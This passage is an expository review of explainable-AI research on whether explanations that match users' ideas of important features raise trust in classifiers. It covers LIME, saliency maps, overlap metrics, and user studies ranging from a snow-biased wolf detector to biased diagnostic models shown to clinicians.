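# Do people trust an AI more when it relies on the features they consider important?

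## Trust, important features and how researchers measure them

A gardener photographs a weed, and an identification app labels it poison ivy. The app also shades the part of the photograph that most influenced the label. If the shading covers the leaflets, which grow in threes, the gardener will probably believe the label and put on gloves. If it covers the fence behind the plant, the gardener will probably doubt the label, even though it is the same and may well be correct.

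People judge one another by their reasons, and researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to users, have run experiments on whether people judge machines the same way. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace the field's present shape to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2016 with users' trust as its central aim. This report asks more narrowly whether people trust an AI system more when it relies on the features they consider important and, if so, whether the system deserves that trust. Most of the experiments with people date from 2016 to 2024. Newer work has moved toward chatbots. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, for example, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) test advice on everyday moral dilemmas.

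### Classifiers, features and explanations

The gardener's app is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier's features are the parts of the input it uses, such as patches of a photograph, words in a text, or a loan applicant's age and income in a table. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical settings learned from training examples, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a network classified a particular photograph as poison ivy.

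Researchers therefore use post hoc explanations, which account for an output after the model has produced it, often with a second, simpler method. One popular method, LIME, hides random patches of the photograph, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The patches with the most weight in the formula become the explanation. Other methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Both kinds of method can produce a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions said to have influenced the model most. The shading in the app is a saliency map.

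Much of the confusion in this literature comes from conflating different virtues of explanations and outputs. Explanation alignment is how far the features in an explanation match those the user considers important. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, give the example of a dog detector, whose saliency map matches what people know about dogs if it highlights the dog rather than the background. (Many papers call this "plausibility". "Alignment" alone could be misread, because in AI safety it means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) The definition does not depend on how the classifier works internally. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation was true to the model.

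Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually used. The shading could cover the leaflets when the classifier had relied on the fence, and the gardener couldn't tell from the picture. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if the simpler method used to explain a model matched it in every respect, the model would already be simple enough to understand without an explanation. Where the two differ, they argue, the explanation's faithfulness is in doubt. This probably proves less than they want, since a simplified account can still be right about which features mattered most, though someone has to check that it is.

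Fidelity is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers give the classifier and the explanation's simple model the same inputs and count how often their outputs agree. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, show why fidelity is a poor substitute for faithfulness. If two features always have the same value, and the classifier uses only one while the simple model uses only the other, the outputs agree on every input. Fidelity is then perfect, even though the explanation names the wrong feature. Real features rarely match perfectly, but many are correlated closely enough for one to serve as a proxy for another, as a postcode can for race. The "faithfulness" score that Han and colleagues use counts matching outputs, so it is closer to fidelity.

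The output can also be correct or incorrect, depending on whether the plant is actually poison ivy. A perfectly faithful explanation can describe how a classifier reached a wrong answer.

These distinctions limit what a gardener can infer from shading in the right places. *VisFIS* (2022) points out that a match between human and machine features is evidence of human-like reasoning only to the extent that the explanation is faithful.

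### Matching reasons and right answers

In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) compared human and model features on pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test classifiers. They used the box that annotators had drawn around the labelled object as the human features, and the patches that LIME picked out as the model's. Their examples include both right and wrong answers, with matching and non-matching features in each case.

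| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons match** | A trailer truck, recognised from almost the whole truck | A vehicle with the label "moped", classified as a motor scooter from the vehicle itself |
| **Reasons do not match** | A snowmobile, recognised from a helmet | A picture with the label "moped", classified as a church from the church in the background |

The snowmobile is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Helmets and snowmobiles tend to appear in the same photographs, so the classifier will do well until a photograph shows a snowmobile without a helmet.

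The moped is a mild example because the dispute is partly over the label, which Boggust and colleagues treat as a known flaw of ImageNet. A worse example would be an app that mistook a box elder seedling for poison ivy because both have leaflets in threes. The app would rely on the same feature as a gardener but identify the wrong plant, and the shading would make the mistake more convincing.

A user normally sees the output and the explanation but doesn't know the correct answer. The user can therefore tell whether the AI's reasons match their own (the rows of the table) but not whether its answer is right (the columns). How well matching reasons indicate a right answer depends on how often the two occur together in that system.

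### Asking people whether they trust a system

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies of explanations and sorted the measures of trust into what people report and what researchers observe them doing. Studies usually measure reported trust with a rating scale. Some use an established questionnaire with many items, most often Trust in Automation, while others ask people to rate a single statement that they trust the system.

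Ratings are easy to collect and capture an attitude before anyone has had to act on it. But researchers can use them to measure very different things under the name "trust". In the ten studies of clinicians that Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, the scales ran from five points to ten. One study used radiologists' confidence scores to measure trust, and another asked physicians whether they intended to use the system. Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. Rong and colleagues cite users who said they trusted a model and then did not follow its suggestions, as well as a medical study in which explanations raised observed trust without significantly raising reported trust.

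Lakkaraju and Bastani put a more direct question to law students who had seen an explanation of a model for bail decisions: "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" Answering yes or no is closer to making a decision than giving a rating is. But a reluctant yes counts the same as an enthusiastic one, and in a group of ten, a single changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points. The question is also about the model as a whole, and someone could sensibly deploy a model but still overrule it on a particular case.

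Han and colleagues recovered some of the missing detail with a recommend-or-reject scale. They asked people to imagine that a company or a regulator had hired them to vet models, and offered five options from recommending the model (+2) through neutral (0) to rejecting it (−2). A mean of 0 is ambiguous, because a group split evenly between +2 and −2 has the same mean as a group with no opinion. Participants also faced no consequences for a bad recommendation.

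Researchers can also ask people how often they think the model is right. Unlike the other survey questions, this one has a true answer. If people estimate that a model is right 90 percent of the time and it scores 70, they overrate it by 20 points. But the estimate doesn't measure whether people are willing to use the model. A patient might believe that a system is right 95 times in 100 and still refuse it because of what happens in the other five. Knowing the average also doesn't tell people which outputs to accept. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, but they got only 49.8 percent of the test items right when they could see its answers. Unless the AI did far worse than usual on those items, participants often overruled it when it was right.

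### Watching what people do

Reliance is whether a user accepts, follows or overrides a model's output. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) measured it in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* with a task in which people predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the most natural version, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and chose between the two. The agreement percentage is the share of all cases in which the final answer matched the model's. The switch percentage is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the model's answer.

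The choice between them matters more than it might seem. Take someone who would have agreed with the model on 80 of 100 cases anyway and never changes an answer. Agreement is 80 percent and switching is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat switching as the stricter measure, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same condition into their definition:

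reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The vertical bar means "given that". When the two answers are the same, researchers can't tell whose advice the person took. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a graded version called weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the AI's answer as a fraction of the distance between that answer and their first guess. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's answer of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of 0.75.

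None of this shows whether the person was wise to switch, so researchers have to count acceptance of right outputs and of wrong outputs separately. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 cases, and people accept 60 of its outputs, 45 right and 15 wrong. A new explanation then raises the number they accept to 80. If the explanation makes people more willing to accept any output, they would accept 60 right and 20 wrong, and overreliance (accepting the output when it is wrong) would rise by a third. If it helps them see which outputs are right, they might accept 70 right and 10 wrong. Total acceptance is 80 in both cases, so it can't show whether the explanation helped people judge the outputs or only persuaded them to accept more.

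Zhang and colleagues re-examined a study by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the model 87 percent. Explanations led people to accept the model's outputs more often, whether those outputs were right or wrong. Accuracy also rose, but the model was so much better than the people that almost any push toward accepting its outputs would have raised it. In their own task, where the gap between person and model was much smaller, Zhang and colleagues found no detectable effect of explanations on accuracy or on how often people switched to the model's answer, though only nine people saw the explanations.

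Guo and colleagues object to the usual ideal of accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, because people cannot know at the time which outputs are right. Suppose that whenever person and system disagree, the system is right nine times in ten, and the person cannot tell when it is wrong. The best policy is then to accept every output, yet every remaining error will count as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This separates the loss from relying too much or too little overall from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Their objection seems right, since accepting a wrong output is not always a lapse of judgement, but there is still a case for counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

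### Scoring the overlap between two sets of features

An experimenter who wants to know whether a match raises trust also needs a number for the match. The common procedure treats each side as a list and counts the overlap. Say a person picks {a, b, c} as the important features and the machine's explanation picks {b, c, d, e}. With the person's list as the standard, b and c are true positives (TP = 2). The machine alone picked d and e, so these are false positives (FP = 2), and it left out a, a false negative (FN = 1). The Sørensen-Dice coefficient, which comes from ecology, is then

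2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4 / (4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

It runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists.

Other studies use intersection over union, also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on at least one list. For the lists above, it is 2/5, or 0.4. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) uses it to compare the words that people highlighted in a text with the words that LIME picked out. The Jaccard index and Dice always rank pairs of lists in the same order, but Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, so a 0.57 in one paper and a 0.4 in another can describe the same amount of agreement. Boggust and colleagues add two one-sided scores. The share of the human's features that the machine also used (here 2/3) is lower when the machine ignores more of them, and the share of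 the machine's features that the human also picked (2/4) is lower when the machine uses more extra features.

Most saliency methods give every feature a score, so researchers must choose a cut-off before they can count how many of the model's important features match people's. Boggust and colleagues kept LIME's top five patches in one analysis, and in another kept every feature that scored more than one standard deviation above the average. Changing the cut-off changes the overlap, even when the model stays the same. *VisFIS* avoids the cut-off by comparing the two sets of graded scores directly, using cosine similarity.

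Calling a feature a false positive also assumes that the person's list is correct. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains why this is a problem. Some models use features that no human would choose. A faithful explanation of such a model has to list those features, which lowers its overlap score. An unfaithful explanation that shows people what they expected would score higher.

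### What surveys of the evidence have found

Most research on explanations and trust has tested whether giving people any explanation raises their trust compared with giving them none. In a survey by Rong and colleagues, about half of the studies that made this comparison reported higher trust, and the rest could not confirm it. In one experiment, explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour raised trust in a simulation but not with real-world footage.

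Findings for clinicians look similar. Of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and in two the result depended on factors such as the form of the explanation. In one of these two mixed studies, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more willing to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

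Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their results section. It corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would produce, with differences between the studies accounting for about 78 percent of the spread by the standard statistic.

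Results are also mixed when researchers measure behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should and not when they shouldn't. Explanations and other aids made reliance more appropriate in seven studies, made it less appropriate in five and had no clear effect in six. In a recent study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy, but adding an explanation did not raise it further, even as people's confidence grew.

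These surveys combine explanations that matched their readers' ideas with explanations that did not. If people trust a system more after a match and less after a mismatch, we would expect roughly a weak average effect and wide disagreement between studies. But differences in tasks, audiences and questionnaires could produce the same pattern, so distinguishing these causes requires experiments that deliberately vary the match.

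## A wolf detector that used snow, and clinicians shown a biased diagnostic model

Researchers can directly test whether trust depends on the features a model uses by building one that relies on something irrelevant, showing people that it does, and seeing whether they stop trusting it. The best-known such experiment found a steep fall in trust, but most later, larger experiments did not.

### How LIME explains one photograph

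The experiment comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different random patches greyed out and records the classifier's probability of "wolf" for each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts those probabilities from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. The formula is limited to a few patches (ten in one of the paper's examples).

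The fitting step looks for the formula *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is one of the altered copies, f(z) is the classifier's output for it, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight.

For example, a photograph might have three patches: the animal, the snow and some trees. If the classifier's probability of "wolf" is 0.9 whenever the snow is visible and 0.2 whenever it is not, the best formula is 0.2 + 0.7 × snow, with zero weight on the animal and the trees. LIME would then display the snow as the explanation.

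The formula describes the classifier only for images similar to that photograph, and it can only explain an answer in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which LIME cannot explain because no patch is responsible for the label. They also tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough that they knew which features (at most ten) mattered for each answer, and it recovered more than 90 percent of them. Nobody can run the same test on a large neural network, because nobody knows which features matter for its answers.

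### Huskies, wolves and 27 graduate students

Ribeiro and colleagues then deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

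The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw the classifier's answers for ten photographs. It labeled eight correctly and got two wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

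Of the 27, 10 trusted the classifier before the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25, as judged by three independent readers.

At the start, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 had mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it for some other reason, perhaps because it made two mistakes in ten. At the end, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. That adds up to 28, and there were only 27 students, so at least one mentioned snow and trusted the classifier anyway.

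No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. Some students might have changed their minds on a second look, and being asked the same question again after seeing new evidence may have suggested to them that they should change their answer. I doubt a second look alone would have raised mentions of snow from 12 to 25, but these effects could explain part of the fall in trust.

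The same paper has a larger test on people without this training. Crowd workers, 100 in each condition, chose between two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". One had learned from raw newsgroup posts and gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The other had learned from the same posts after researchers removed many such words. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 percent against 88.6), but the second was more accurate on newly collected web pages (69.0 percent against 57.3). Workers who saw LIME's explanations of both side by side usually picked the second, about 90 percent of the time according to *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020). Here, whether a classifier's reasons were sensible was a better guide to its performance on the new pages than its accuracy on held-out posts.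 But the workers had to choose one of the two, so we don't know whether they would have rejected the first if they had seen it alone.

In a contrasting example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a Google image network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They argue that this explanation increases trust in the network, even though the label is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. They may be right about the network, but a user who acts on the label will still be wrong.

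### Biased models in hospital diagnosis

The students only had to judge the algorithm, whereas a clinician has to diagnose a patient and the model is one source of information among several. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

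Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, then six with a model's score for each diagnosis. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a biased one, and the clinicians weren't told which. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations along with the scores and 231 to see only the scores.

The trial's registry record, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* on trials.co, describes three biased models, of which each clinician saw one. One model always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and the third did so for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. The explanations were saliency maps laid over the X-ray, and appeared whenever a score was above 50.

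Without AI, clinicians were right on 73.0 percent of their diagnoses. The table gives the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with saliency maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with saliency maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

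The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. According to The Hospitalist, most of the damage came from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Saliency maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval of −2.7 to +7.2, so they may have done nothing or may have undone more than half of the harm. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians were less accurate than with no AI at all.

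Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' maps concentrated on areas unrelated to the illness and that the team had expected participants to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes two of the images. In one, the standard model's map covered part of the lung of a patient with pneumonia. In the other, the age-biased model's map highlighted the bones around the lungs of a patient who didn't have pneumonia, and some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

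Many participants may not have known to look for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 percent of them were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. A saliency map also shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not what it detected there. A clinician who saw highlighted collarbones might not realize that the model was treating them as a sign of old age, and could dismiss the highlighting as imprecision in the map.

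Two of the three biases pose a further difficulty because they involve real risk factors. Old age raises the risk of pneumonia, and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. In Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), co-author Michael Sjoding describes a map that highlighted body fat when the model diagnosed heart failure. A clinician who understood the map might have thought body fat was a fairly good reason for the diagnosis. The model's fault was treating a risk factor as if it were enough to make the diagnosis, which the map doesn't show.

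Clinicians may also not look at explanations much when advice is bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had 19 intensive-care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while prescribing for a mannequin in a simulated ward. A screen showed a recommended dose, either safe or unsafe, with four kinds of explanation beside it. The doctors looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe (a mean of 962 fixations against 704), but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. They fixated on each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. With so few doctors, the researchers could not tell whether that difference was real. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how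 much they had looked at it.

Much of the same Michigan team studied respiratory failure again, with 259 clinicians, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). Inaccurate predictions again did harm, lowering the share of correct treatment decisions from 62 percent without AI to 50 percent with it. This time the researchers hid the bad predictions instead of explaining them. Accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians who read that the model "defers to you" were more likely to leave conditions untreated that needed treatment. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which a working hospital could not do. The study confirms that clinicians follow wrong predictions, but it did not test explanations, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the finding about saliency maps.

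### Bad explanations attached to a good model

In the hospital trial the biased model had both worse reasons and worse answers. Chu and colleagues separated the two. They asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs, and most of the workers also saw a guess from a neural network. The network's guess came from the same good model in every main condition. Only the saliency map differed:

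- Some participants saw the model's own map, which concentrated on the eyes and the lines of the face.
- Some saw a map from a different model, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. It often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- Some saw random blobs near the edge of the picture, unconnected to any model.

Chu and colleagues measured trust as the difference in years between the participant's guess and the model's. Neither kind of faulty map significantly increased that difference compared with showing no map, even for photographs on which the model's guess was poor. Participants also rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were on a seven-point scale. The model's own maps averaged 5.37, the background maps 5.05 and the random blobs 4.71.

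This result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers estimate that random maps could have pushed guesses as much as 1.48 years further from the model's, which they accept would be sizeable. The measure is also imprecise, because participants in these conditions gave only one guess and some would have agreed with the model anyway. Random assignment keeps this from favouring one group, but the imprecision still makes small differences harder to detect.

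Some participants clearly noticed that the maps were wrong. One who had seen random blobs commented that the model was bad at recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Participants would probably have done worse if they had rejected the model because of the maps. People guessing alone were off by 10.0 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for people who saw the model's guess with a random map. In this experiment, participants' own sense of whether an age looked right was a better guide to the model than the faulty maps were.

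### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Snow behind a wolf is easy to recognise as a shortcut once someone points it out. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users do not know which shortcut to expect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added one of three signals to the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

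Saliency maps did highlight the tag when it was in the picture. But an engineer who inspected only untagged X-rays would have to notice that the maps looked subtly different from those of a sound model, and the engineer has no sound model to compare against. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model was not using it, so a user who believed such a map would lose trust in a sound model.

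Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
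|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who got no warning, every type of explanation reduced trust in the shortcut model. Its median rating fell from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues stress that these participants never clearly rejected the model. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores clearly rejected it. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on ideas defined in advance, such as "stripes", so they can expose only shortcuts that someone has already thought of. The medians are also rough, since the shortcut model had a higher median rating than the sound one among warned participants who saw no explanation.

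*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. But it scores the explanations themselves, and people may miss differences that a scoring method can detect.

### Why the students noticed

Training probably contributed to the husky result, but it can't be the only reason for it. The students had learned about misleading correlations, and nearly half suspected the snow before they saw any explanation, whereas most of the clinicians did not know that a model could be systematically biased. But the crowd workers who compared the two religion classifiers had no such training and still chose well. Adebayo and colleagues' participants did not reject the shortcut, even though many had built models themselves.

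How easily people can name the wrong feature also matters. The husky classifier's fault is simply that it relies on snow, and "Posting" is obviously not a religious word, whereas bone density on an X-ray needs interpretation. But blobs at the edge of a portrait are also a very obvious fault, and they did not significantly lower trust in the age-guessing model.

I think the task made the largest difference. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether the algorithm would work in the real world and how it told the animals apart, which is close to asking them to find the flaw. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and the people guessing ages had to be accurate, with a bonus for the best performers. The explanation was useful to them only if it helped with the case in front of them. Someone can also conclude that a model has a systematic flaw and still accept a particular answer because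 it looks plausible. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the task mattered most, and only Adebayo and colleagues varied the instructions within a single study. Their warning made people reject the shortcut model only when the explanation gave scores for named concepts.

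## Image and text classifiers that gave sensible or senseless reasons

The students who stopped trusting the wolf detector were right to do so, because it relied on snow. But an explanation can look just as odd when a model works well. People who reject a good model because its reasons look odd trust it too little, and they lose the benefit of its answers.

### Cats, dogs and patches of fur

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. The researchers had actually chosen the labels themselves, so that either 95 or 70 percent were right, and had drawn the explanations by hand as coloured boxes. Sensible boxes covered features such as eyes, ears and paws, while senseless ones covered nondescript fur or trees in the background.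 Each student saw one level of accuracy and either sensible boxes, senseless boxes or none, which made six groups of about ten.

The students could easily tell cats from dogs, so they could see every mistake the system made. They also had to say whether they agreed with each label. They then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. The share they expected it to get right was an indirect estimate of its accuracy. Finally, they estimated its accuracy directly, as a percentage.

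Students who had seen senseless boxes underestimated the system's accuracy. Their indirect estimates were significantly lower than those of students who had seen sensible boxes or none. The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether the system had been right 95 or 70 percent of the time. The type of box accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in how far the indirect estimates were from the accuracy the students had observed. The effect on direct estimates was weaker (13 percent), and students who had seen senseless boxes differed significantly only from those who had seen none. Sensible boxes did not detectably raise either estimate.

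Nourani and colleagues did not ask the students whether they trusted the system. They infer lower trust from the lower estimates, citing *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), which found that the accuracy people observe affects both how much they say they trust a model and whether they switch to its answer.

How wrong the students were is debatable. A classifier that recognised dogs by the trees behind them might well do worse on new photographs. No classifier existed, so nobody can say how it would have done on the 50 new ones, and the researchers could only compare the students' predictions with the record given for the first 40. But they also point out that an accurate model may rely on a patch of grass or fur, in which case a perfectly faithful explanation would lead people to undervalue the model.

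This result seems to conflict with that of Chu and colleagues, who found that random saliency maps did not significantly lower trust in the age-guessing model. The task may again explain the difference, since the students had to judge the whole system rather than individual answers.

Nourani and colleagues also argue that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than its past results. Their analysis can't show this, because it measured the gap between estimated and observed accuracy, not how much the estimates rose as observed accuracy rose.

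### Accuracy against explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, compared the two more directly. They asked people to imagine managing a company's social media account and looking for offensive tweets. Each of the 286 participants included in the analysis sorted 15 tweets alone, then sorted them again with a classifier's labels beside them. The three classifiers correctly labeled 97, 76 and 3 percent of test tweets. The researchers made the worst classifier by training the best one on reversed labels.

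Some participants saw highlights on the four words that mattered most to the classifier, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights. The researchers checked the highlights by deleting all the other words and running the classifiers again. The classifiers gave their original label at least 97 percent of the time when only the four most important words remained, and 64 to 74 percent of the time when only the random words remained.

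Stated trust was the mean score on a 19-item questionnaire, from 1 to 5. Observed trust was how often participants switched to the classifier's wrong label after sorting a tweet correctly themselves. This also measures overreliance. Each cell of the table gives stated trust, then observed trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Real highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7; 36% | 2.7; 17% | 3.0; 6% |
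| 76% | 2.6; 12% | 2.2; 13% | 2.6; 11% |
| 3% | 1.9; 7% | 2.0; 7% | 2.0; 9% |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do. Much of the evidence for this comes from the classifier that was nearly always wrong, where trust stayed low whatever explanation it gave. For the other two classifiers, the effects of accuracy and explanations were closer in size. Without highlights, going from 97 to 76 percent accuracy lowered stated trust by 0.4 points. Adding random highlights to the 76 percent classifier lowered it by another 0.4.

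The researchers describe the random highlights as having low fidelity, but participants had little means of checking that and could mostly react only to how sensible the words looked. Even the real highlights never raised stated trust, and with the best classifier they lowered it from 3.0 to 2.7. The researchers suggest that this classifier relied on statistical patterns, which clashed with the human-like reasoning people expected. If so, this is a real case of what Nourani and colleagues simulated, in which people thought less of a good model because its explanation was accurate.

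With the best classifier, participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust but switched to its wrong labels only 6 percent of the time. Those who saw the real highlights reported less trust but switched 36 percent of the time. These percentages are rough, because each participant had only about one chance to make this mistake with the best classifier, and each group had only about 32 people. The difference was statistically significant, though, and would mean that the highlights lowered stated trust but increased overreliance. Perhaps seeing a highlighted word persuaded people that a particular tweet was offensive, even if the highlighting as a whole did not impress them.

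Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on behaviour in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, in which 218 people rated job applicants with help from a system's scores. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. When the scores were 40 percent too low, people who saw explanations kept their ratings closer to the scores than people who didn't.

### Whether any reason will do

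An empty reason contains nothing that could conflict with a user's own ideas. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the copying job was small, 60 percent agreed when given no reason, 94 percent when told the person was in a rush, and 93 percent when told only that the person had to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same comparison with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations,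 compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group and reported the numbers without testing them for significance. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that users would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. The group without explanations seems not to have seen this promise.

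Larger experiments give little support to the idea that any reason, even an empty one, raises trust. None of the highlights in the tweet experiment raised stated trust. Chu and colleagues found that even the age-guessing model's own saliency maps did not bring people's guesses significantly closer to its answers. Empty reasons may persuade people mainly when they can't judge the answer for themselves. People can judge whether a tweet is offensive and have at least some idea of how old a face looks, but the people using the nutrition app had no way to tell whether the diet would work.

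### Users who can recognise a mistake

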